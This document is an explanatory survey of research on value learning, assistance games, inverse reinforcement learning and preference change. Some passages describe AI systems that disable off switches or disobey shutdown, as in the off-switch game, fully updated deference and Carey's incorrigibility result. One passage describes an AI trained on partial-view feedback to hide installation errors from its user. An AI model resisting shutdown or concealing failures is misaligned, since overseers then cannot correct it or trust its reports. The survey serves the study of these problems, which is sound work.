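- deferring to a human who never misjudges the action: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0
- deferring to a human who judges wrongly 20% of the time: 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 7.1

A faultless human stops the robot only when stopping is better, so waiting for her decision can't make the expected result worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any beliefs the robot might have. But if the human is wrong 20% of the time and good actions are nine times as common as harmful ones, the robot does better to act without asking. The human would prevent most of the harmful actions, but she would also block a fifth of the good ones.

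| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring, no errors | Deferring, 20% errors | Error rate above which the robot should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 9.85 | 9.9 | 7.91 | 0.5% |

The robot's decision depends on its estimate of how often the human is wrong, which is part of its mistake model. At 90% confidence, a robot that puts her error rate at 3% will wait, while one that puts it at 20% will go ahead. Her true error rate affects the decision only if the robot has estimated it correctly, so a robot that wrongly considers her careless will ignore her even though it is trying to help.

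Sometimes the robot is right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. They model human error more realistically than the table does, with a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

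Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes deference more attractive, provided her choices track the action's value. But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be much less useful, and this loss would grow with the number of options it had.

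In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference to the robot, which uses it to estimate the value of the action. If the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, and the second row of the table shows that even uncertainty may not be enough.

A false assumption about people can also take away their control without a robot disabling anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, the shape she wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for her shape, and she puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wanted the other shape would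 have done this half the time, so its probability for hers rises only to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot then finishes the wrong shape. If she had put the block on top, it would have been even surer of the wrong shape, so no move would have helped her. The same thing happens whenever the starting probability is below one third.

They solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, which would have made that goal clear, so the robot can rule that shape out when she puts the block at the side. This works perfectly in games where a single move can distinguish every possible goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the assumption makes a robot easier to direct even if the person isn't really trying to teach it. They tested this only on the block-building task, and no single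 action could reveal what someone wants for the distant future.

### From small games to Minecraft and language models

After the *Value Learning* series, Shah worked on assistance games. In 2020 he and others published *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which compares assistance with the usual approach of learning a reward function first and acting on it later. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), that work showed that an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning does. One reason to expect this is that an assistant can start with work that will be useful whatever the person wants, and leave the rest until it has learned more.

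Such results came from small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while its own has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this game, a person builds a house in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block earns +1 and each incorrect one −1.

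PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, was almost no help. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build very little. The best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero learns to predict the house and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to plan with a search method adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. It built 27% of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 actions, compared with 200 when building alone.

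Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a chatbot. They used a more realistic simulated human for this comparison:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the human would do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
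| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when somebody removed a block from a wall that was too tall, AssistanceZero removed the other excess blocks.

The comparison favours AssistanceZero in some ways. The imitating assistant learned from only about nine recorded sessions with the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test the full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because it was hard to apply to the game. But the experiment shows that an assistant can act usefully while uncertain which of an enormous number of possible goals a person has.

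It also shows how much depends on the model of the human. Simulated players that chose their actions almost optimally were poor predictors of real ones. One completed 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players completed 42%. Models based on recordings of real players did much better. Laidlaw and colleagues could build these models because they had given each player a blueprint, so they knew each player's goal as well as their actions. Nobody has an equivalent blueprint for a person's values, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a problem for inferring values but not for inferring goals in *Minecraft*.

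Laidlaw and colleagues suggested using assistance games to train language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the framework while a language model is in use, with no further training. The assistant lists possible meanings of a request and gives each one a weight. It simulates possible answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement in its help outweighs the trouble to the user.

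For example, suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. The right action is worth 10 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. Acting at once has an expected value of 5 and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong action, which also subtracts 1, the expected value of acting at once is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, so the assistant should act without asking.

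On household planning tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A language model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that general reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer. Another language model simulated the users, so the figures don't show how well the method infers real people's preferences.

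Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for assistance games that people and machines play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the players' average reward is at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. The person's preferences may change from round to round, much as in the model Shah had hoped to study when he discussed instrumental goals, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn if preferences can change in response to what it does, which was Dai's worry.

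Their guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after each round. These requirements are reasonable for a task with a score. But to judge whether a new technology has made someone's life better, people would first have to agree on how to calculate the score.

### Whether this is ambitious value learning

Russell's aim is ambitious by every definition in the debate. A machine built to realise people's preferences over whole futures needs a utility function for those futures, or at least a set of possible functions with a probability for each. Such a machine differs from the system Shah criticised because nobody has to settle on one function before it starts work.

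Russell may also expect the machine to infer less than this suggests. Christiano once discussed the question with him and warned that he might have misunderstood, but his impression was that Russell wants the machine to learn people's preferences about how to deliberate on moral questions. The machine would then carry out that deliberation in a way people endorse, without trying to infer their answers about population ethics directly. Christiano found this view very reasonable. It resembles his own suggestion that narrow learning could help people think, except that the machine does the thinking.

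If Christiano understood him correctly, Russell uses a fairly modest kind of inference for an ambitious purpose. People show some of their standards for good reasoning every day, when they check a source or ask a friend to find the flaw in a plan, so there is more evidence about those standards than about the value of creatures that don't exist yet. But the machine will reach conclusions about such creatures and act on them. It also has to decide whose standards to use, and from what time.

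The formal game leaves out deliberation, because the human observes θ from the start. She may express herself badly or make mistakes, but she can't be undecided about what she wants. A defender could reply that θ stands for what she would conclude after deliberating well, but then she doesn't know θ either, and the robot needs a theory of how her present behaviour relates to conclusions she hasn't reached.

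*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) covers a simple case of this kind, in which a robot helps someone who is still learning how rewarding her options are. In simulations, robots with a correct model of how the person learned could help several kinds of imperfect learner. A robot designed on the assumption that she already knew the best option and only made occasional mistakes could leave her worse off than no robot. Moral deliberation is much harder to model than repeated choices between a few options, so a robot that helps with it could go wrong in more ways.

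### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch example, a faultless human's veto is worth 0.5 to a robot that is 90% sure its action is good, 0.05 to one that is 99% sure, and 0.005 to one that is 99.9% sure. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it learns. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. In Shah's summary of the argument, an uncertain machine gathers information until it can't reduce its uncertainty further. It then maximises the average over the remaining possibilities, as a machine with a fixed objective would, and may disable its off switch for the same reasons.

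The machine may still be uncertain at that stage. Suppose it gives the action the same 90% chance of being good, but believes that its user would object either way because of an old prejudice. It learns nothing from her objection, so acting is still worth 8.5. The robot in the off-switch game deferred because it expected to learn from its user's decision, but this machine has no reason to defer because its user's decision can't reduce its uncertainty.

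Shah thought this was a problem only if the machine's beliefs about the reward were wrong. A machine that had correctly learned everything would know that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed, so acting on its best estimate should lead to good outcomes. This is a fair answer to the claim that fully updated machines must be dangerous. But it makes safety depend on the machine having inferred people's values well enough, which is what the older argument for ambitious value learning required.

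In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, by Shah's account, Ryan Carey showed that a robot with false beliefs about the reward may disobey an instruction to shut down. Carey argued that an off switch should work even if the robot's beliefs are wrong, because it is a last resort for when every other safety measure has failed. Shah agreed that such a robot would probably disobey, but he thought Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections were serious only if designers couldn't give the machine even reasonable starting probabilities, which he considered a strong claim.

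Russell answers in *Human Compatible* that a machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the data badly. Shah thought this could work in principle but might need too much computing power.

Russell's answer deals with a machine that has ruled out the true hypothesis. It is less useful when a false hypothesis explains the data as well as the true one, as in the case of the cake-eater who might secretly prefer salad. If the machine starts with 99% confidence in the false hypothesis and 1% in the true one, and both predict everything she does equally well, those probabilities will not change however long it watches her. It will also have no reason to look for more complicated hypotheses, because its predictions are good. Only the normative assumptions it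 starts with can prevent this.

A machine may also have a reason to disable its switch long before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide whether to act. Shah imagined a robot that disabled its switch and then did nothing but watch until it understood why its user had wanted to turn it off. He didn't think this was obviously bad. But doing nothing is acceptable only if the robot is right that it is harmless, and Carey wanted a switch that would work even when the robot was wrong.

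### Assistance without inferred preferences

Some researchers still aim to build machines that assist people, but without inferring their preferences. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) train a machine to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much her present choices affect what happens later. More exactly, empowerment is the mutual information between her current action and future states of the world, summed over time, with later steps discounted.

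Suppose a woman is in a room with two locked doors. She stays where she is whichever one she tries, so her choice carries 0 bits of information about where she will be. If a robot unlocks both doors and she is equally likely to use either, her choice carries 1 bit. The robot has helped her without finding out which room she wanted. This formalizes Shah's suggestion that an assistant preserve option value when it isn't sure what its user wants.

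Myers and colleagues proved that greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward over long periods. The proof assumes that people are noisily rational, that they can eventually reach any state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so that a kitchen fire is as likely a goal as dinner. The robot can increase empowerment without a model of human mistakes, but the proof that this helps people relies on one, the assumption of noisy rationality.

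They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare meals together, with a program trained on human play in the role of the person. The scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

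Empowerment did best in all three kitchens, but the methods it was compared with were weak. Reward inference did about as well as random behaviour in two of the kitchens and much worse in the third. The reward inference method also didn't plan for what the assistant might learn later, as a full solution of an assistance game would. Still, the results show that a bad guess about what someone wants can be worse than no guess.

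*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that help people write code. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation to which another language model assigns a total probability above a threshold. If the threshold were 50% and each successive piece of text had a probability of 95%, the assistant would write 13 pieces and stop. It writes the predictable parts and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer.

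An empowering assistant might refuse to help the man who wants to be permanently certain that God exists, because certainty would leave him with fewer options. But by the same measure it might discourage a couple from having a child. Myers and colleagues raise this case themselves, noting that parents have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday. To treat the two requests differently, the assistant would need to know something about what these people want from life. Developers would also have to choose whose empowerment to increase, and Myers and colleagues warn that somebody could reverse the objective and use it to handicap political opponents.

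## Whether behaviour can reveal what people value

Both sides accept that a learner needs a mistake model, because behaviour alone can't show what a person values. They disagree about how good the model has to be and whether anyone can supply it. The *Value Learning* series argued that every model would be partly false, while Armstrong and Russell hoped that designers could learn or assume one that was good enough. Since 2018 researchers have tested this hope with simulations, a few recordings of real people and theorems.

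### Learning people's biases from data

Shah himself made one of the first attempts to learn people's biases from their behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late because she misjudged the work. A learner that attributes her behaviour to a love of short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

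Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn them. The network modelled the person's planner, which turns her reward function and her surroundings into behaviour. The learner inferred both the planner and the reward function from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and either that she plans nearly optimally or that the learner already knows her reward function in some of the tasks.

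Shah and colleagues tested the idea on twelve programs that moved around grids of 14 × 14 squares. One program planned perfectly. Others were diverted by nearby rewards, planned only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping sideways, and each program also had a noisy version. They scored each learned reward function by how much of the true reward a perfect planner earned when using it.

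| What the learner assumes | Share of the maximum reward, average of twelve programs |
|---|---|
| Only that planning stays the same across tasks | 2.6% |
| Optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Nearly optimal behaviour, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Known rewards in most tasks, with biases to be learned | 89.5% |

Learning the biases gained 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming noisy rationality. But the network was a poor planner, and Shah and colleagues thought this lost more than learning the biases gained. When the program was perfectly optimal, an exact planner reached 98.1%, while the learner that knew some rewards reached 86.9%. However, the exact planner did well only when its assumption about the program was roughly true. It earned 8.7% with the noisy version of the same program and averaged 71.9% across all twelve programs.

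The learner in the top row of the table predicted behaviour best, even though the reward function it had learned was almost worthless. When the walls of the grid moved, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal program's actions, compared with 62.0% for the learner that knew some rewards. This fits Steinhardt's warning that a misspecified learner could predict well and still be wrong about values.

The experiment supports the case of those who kept trying to infer preferences, because it shows that a few assumptions can make a useless learner fairly good. It doesn't show that people satisfy those assumptions, and Shah and colleagues thought people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The assumption that rewards are known is more realistic than it sounds, at least for small tasks, since Laidlaw and colleagues met it by giving *Minecraft* players a blueprint. Filan suggested paying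 people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one.

When he discussed the work with Filan in December 2020, Shah was fairly confident that nobody could safely learn a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimise it perfectly. He still expected a helpful AI to infer preferences. If asked to design a city, for example, it might read about earlier cities, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who made the request. He imagined that watching people do the task would supply much less than a fifth of its evidence.

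### Mistakes that carry information

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biased people's behaviour can reveal more about their preferences than rational people's does. In their driving simulation, a driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars however much she cares about speed, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver leaves the road to overtake if she cares a lot about speed and merges if she cares less, so an observer who knows that she is short-sighted can learn something about her preference from what she does.

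The simulation had four possible sets of preferences. A learner that knew nothing would have a log loss of 1.386, where log loss measures how little probability the learner gives to the truth. Its log loss was still 1.383 after it watched the driver who planned furthest ahead, but 0.690 after it watched the most short-sighted driver, about what it would get by narrowing four possibilities to two. Chan and colleagues also tried eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. Given enough data, seven of the eight could be more informative than perfect rationality if the bias had the right strength.

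The learner had this advantage only when it used the right model of the person's mistakes. If it treated a biased person as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. For example, if four possibilities start out equally likely and the learner wrongly reduces the true one to 1%, its log loss rises from 1.4 to 4.6. But Chan and colleagues found that the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

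This weakens one reason for the retreat, since human irrationality is not in itself an obstacle to inference. It also makes the choice of mistake model more important. All the irrational people in these tests were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explained, experimenters need to know what real people want before they can test a mistake model on them. If they infer this from behaviour or statements, they already need a mistake model, and an error in it would go unnoticed.

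### How accurate the mistake model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model of people's mistakes can still lead to badly wrong values. Better psychology therefore isn't guaranteed to solve the problem gradually. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any finite record of behaviour and any assumed model of the person, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as we like in every situation, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong.

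Suppose a learner observes a driver pressing the accelerator 37% of the way down. The driver behaves just as the learner assumes, except that if she has one particular goal, she is far more likely to press it within a tiny range around 37%. Because the range is so narrow, her overall behaviour barely differs from what the learner expects, but the learner misses the strongest clue to her goal.

Hong and colleagues considered such people too contrived to worry about much. They ruled them out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never turn her towards vanilla. They then proved that

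expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the learner's model of it, and c is a positive constant from the log-concavity assumption. If c = 4 and D = 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, a typical error of 0.1. Halving D halves the bound on the squared error.

They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as Hong and colleagues changed its model from near-perfect play to a model of these players. This is encouraging for ambitious value learning because the errors were real human errors. But the learner had to infer only one number, and the experimenters knew the answer. The proof also assumes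 that the data would identify the true reward if the mistake model were right. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails, and warned that someone who relied on the bound there could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which false assumptions are harmless for every possible true reward function, even with unlimited data. One of their results concerns noisy rationality.

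Fix an environment, including its discount factor and the probability of each outcome of each action. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. A noisily rational person with reward function R chooses a with probability proportional to

exp(ψ(R) × Q*(s, a))

where ψ(R) is a positive number. This is the β of the cake example, and it may depend on the reward function but not on the state. The learner assumes one such rule, while people actually follow a different rule g. The theorem states that the learner is guaranteed to find a reward function that ranks all policies correctly if and only if g is also a rule of this form, with another positive function in place of ψ. So the learner can be wrong about how noisy people are, but about nothing else.

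Suppose a woman often chooses between two lunches and between two pension funds. The better lunch is worth 1 more to her than the other, and the better fund is worth 2 more. The learner assumes that β = 1.

| How she really chooses | Picks the better lunch | Picks the better pension | Differences the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 for both | 73% | 88% | 1 and 2 |
| β = 2 for both | 88% | 98% | 2 and 4 |
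| β = 1 for lunch, 0.25 for pensions | 73% | 62% | 1 and 0.5 |

In the second row the learner doubles both differences, which doesn't change how it ranks her options. In the third row she is more careless about pensions than about lunch. The learner still ranks the lunches and the pensions correctly, but it infers that lunch matters twice as much as the pension, when the reverse is true. An assistant that relied on these estimates and had time to help with only one of them would choose lunch.

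Skalse and Abate also proved that the conditions are looser if the learner only has to find the best policy, and not rank all the others. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can then succeed as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. Shah had told Filan something similar two years earlier, that a usable model should give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one. But the woman who takes cake because it is at eye level breaks this condition, since she chooses the worse option more often. Shah said that a learner that assumes noisy rationality treats a systematic mistake like a coin that comes up tails every time the person faces the same decision. The learner will usually infer that she wanted the result.

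None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even if the learner only has to find the best policy. Suppose a student goes to a party worth 8 to her tonight instead of revising for an exam whose result is worth 10 to her next week. She discounts by a factor of 0.7 a week, so the result is worth only 7 to her now. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.95 will conclude that she values the result at no more than about 8.4. If it uses the same factor to plan for her, it will send her to the party, although the result's true value of 10, discounted by 0.95, makes revising worth 9.5. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

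The 2022 theorems classify a reward function only as equivalent to the true one or not, so they don't show how bad a slightly wrong one would be. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed the size of the errors in the inferred reward and concluded that very mild misspecification can make them very large.

This is consistent with the hopeful result of Hong and colleagues, which depends on log-concavity and on data that identify the reward. Researchers who want to infer values need evidence that such conditions hold when people make important choices, and landing a simulated spacecraft is very different from making such a choice. For those who retreated, the theorems confirm that correcting a mistake model bit by bit gives no general guarantee. Later in 2024, Skalse and Abate wrote in *Partial Identifiability and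 Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody could realistically eliminate ambiguity and misspecification, "except possibly in very narrow domains". They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on learners that are wrong about which options a person had. For example, a learner that doesn't know the salad had sold out will infer too much from a choice of cake. A narrow assistant can make the same error, but its user can correct it at the next meal.

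### What unlimited data would leave open

Even with a correct model of people's mistakes, several reward functions may predict the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues set out to describe which reward functions remain indistinguishable under each kind of data. They treat this ambiguity as harmless if all the remaining functions lead to the same result in the intended use.

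| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward function that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour, with β known | Potential shaping, and changes that keep the average reward of each action the same |
| A ranking of whole courses of events | Any change that keeps the ranking, such as doubling every reward |

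Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. If γ = 1 and Φ is 5 at home and 0 elsewhere, a commuter gains 5 when she comes home and loses 5 when she leaves. The two cancel over a day, so she has no reason to behave differently. An AI that learned the shaped reward would make the same plans as one that learned the original.

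Changes that keep an action's average reward the same can do more harm. Suppose a restaurant offers a surprise dish that is fish half the time and meat the other half. A customer values fish at 10 and meat at 0, so the surprise is worth 5 to her. A learner that swaps these values will predict her orders perfectly. If the restaurant then lets customers choose between fish and meat, the learner will order meat for her.

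Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that this problem is general. Even with a correct mistake model, none of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward function will still recommend the best policy after the discount factor or the effects of actions change. This is a serious problem for ambitious value learning, which by definition needs a function that works in any situation. It also supports Armstrong's claim that methods which agree in everyday life may give different answers elsewhere. When an outcome is impossible, as the widow's treatment for grief once was, behaviour does not limit the reward a learner may assign to that outcome.

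New situations also provide new data. Skalse and Abate note that Cao and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by combining information from several environments. In the restaurant, a single choice between fish and meat would be enough. But the learner gets that information only after the menu has changed, so an AI can use it only if it keeps learning, as Shah recommended, rather than fixing its utility function beforehand.

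Recent work has not removed these limits. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour identifies rewards only up to shaping, however rich the data. Economists met the same obstacle in the 1990s, when they tried to recover people's preferences, beliefs and discount factors together. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that they can't do this without further restrictions. Inference is easier when the reward is known. For instance, researchers can assume that a player who is serving wants to win the game, and use her choices to study her beliefs.

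Researchers can also get a unique answer by adding a rule that selects one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. One such function is the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. For the woman who takes cake 70% of the time, it gives −0.357 for cake and −1.204 for salad. The difference is 0.847, as before. The rule makes calculation easier, but it is a convention and provides no evidence about what she wants.

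Other researchers have relaxed their assumptions or lowered their aims. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers rewards from games without assuming that everyone plays perfectly. It measures how far each player falls short of a good response to the others, but leaves open whether these measures capture human irrationality. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward function that predicts roughly the same responses to another player as the exact one would. In some cases, a learner can't make even these predictions arbitrarily accurate. A reward function good enough for one game is closer to what the narrow approach requires than to a full account of someone's values.

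Language models could supply some of the missing assumptions, because they have learned from human writing what people usually count as a wish or a mistake. But writing is also behaviour, so somebody still has to decide which of its judgements to trust.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The narrow approach relies heavily on people's judgements of what a machine has done, and those judgements can mislead a learner too. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied RLHF when the people giving feedback can't see everything. In one of their examples, an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the log that a person reads. If the log shows a successful driver installation and then nothing, the reader can't tell whether the AI stopped there or went on, failed and hid the error.

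Suppose the AI could try to install a second program after the driver, with a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 2 to the user, failure is worth −4 and stopping is worth 0, so the AI should stop. When the user sees no log entry after the driver's, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and rates the result at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

| What the AI does | Average true value | Average rating |
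|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 0 | −0.4 |
| Tries the second program and shows any errors | −1 | −1 |
| Tries the second program and hides any errors | −1 | 0.8 |

Training on these ratings would teach the AI to try the installation and hide its failures. The mistake is treating the user's rating as a judgement of what happened, when she is judging what she thinks happened. She isn't irrational, and she even allows for the possibility that the AI is hiding something.

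A better learner could model her beliefs. It would then treat −0.4 as an average of two values, with 10% of the weight on a hidden failure and 90% on stopping. Values of −4 and 0 fit, but so do 5 and −1, which would mean that she likes hidden failures. The learner can rule out the second pair if it assumes that a failure is equally bad whether or not she sees it. That assumption is easy to make about software, but the learner also has to get her level of suspicion right, and Lang and colleagues point out that this may differ from one situation to another.

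A narrow task helps only if the user can see how it went. As AI systems do longer and more complicated work, people will see a smaller share of it, which counts against the view that feedback makes inference safe.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to infer

All this work tries to recover preferences, usually as a reward function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target. They argue that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good pharmacist, for example, follows the standards of her profession when she refuses to sell a dangerous dose, without first working out everything the customer wants from life.

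If they are right, more accurate inference would not fix ambitious value learning, because even a perfectly learned reward function would be the wrong thing to maximise. Their proposal is closer to Shah's suggestion that AI systems learn and follow human norms. Norms should also be easier to learn than private values, since people state them, teach them and object when someone breaks them.

A machine that learns norms by watching people still needs a mistake model. If most people drive at 35 on a road with a speed limit of 30, their speed alone doesn't show whether they accept 35 as the real standard or know they are breaking the rule. The machine could ask, but drivers used to going at 35 may answer differently from people who live beside the road.

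## Evidence on whether AI systems change the values they learn from

A narrow learner's mistakes are tolerable as long as its users notice and correct them. In the long run, this works only if their corrections remain trustworthy. If using it gradually changes what people care about in ways they would have rejected, as Wei Dai feared, their feedback will reinforce the change instead of correcting it.

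Studies of AI influence may measure changes in opinions, behaviour or values, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces her that the forest is only scrubland, she may change her opinion of the development while caring about forests as much as before. If she lets the chatbot write her public comment and it misstates her view, her behaviour has changed but her opinion hasn't. Her values change only if she comes to care less about forests compared with, say, jobs. Even that needn't be value corruption, because she may have good reasons for the change.

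### A model of people whose preferences change

The guarantees that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for assistance games exclude changes in preferences that the assistant causes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied exactly those changes. In their model, the world has a state s and the person has a "cognitive state" θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The AI's action a affects what happens to both, with probabilities

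T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any event, including one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. So she can object now to something she would later enjoy.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He doesn't want to see them, but if he sees them, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. In another, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but afterwards she has more energy and is glad the trainer nudged her.

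Both examples use the same numbers. In the original state, the person scores each step at 10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it intervenes. In the new state, the scores are −100 for doing nothing and 100 for intervening. The person returns to the original state if the AI stops. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give the AI. Over five steps, the totals are:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | AI does nothing | AI always intervenes | AI's choice |
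|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | 50 | 300 | Intervene |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | 50 | 500 | Intervene |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | 50 | −500 | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the AI | 50 | −500 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not change her | 50 | Not allowed | Do nothing |
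| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
| Privileged | Whichever version the designers choose | 50 or −500 | −500 or 500 | Depends on the designers |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the AI | Allowed | Not allowed | Do nothing |

Most people would probably want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. But a rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike. An AI with the real-time or final objective makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and an AI with any of five other objectives leaves Diana on her sofa. The privileged objective gets both cases right if designers choose Bob's original judgement and Diana's later one, but this requires them to decide which changes are good. This supports Armstrong's claim that nobody can define manipulation without using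 some human values.

Carroll and colleagues argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. A recommender system that learns from clicks resembles the real-time objective, because people click on what they want at that moment. RLHF resembles the final objective, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

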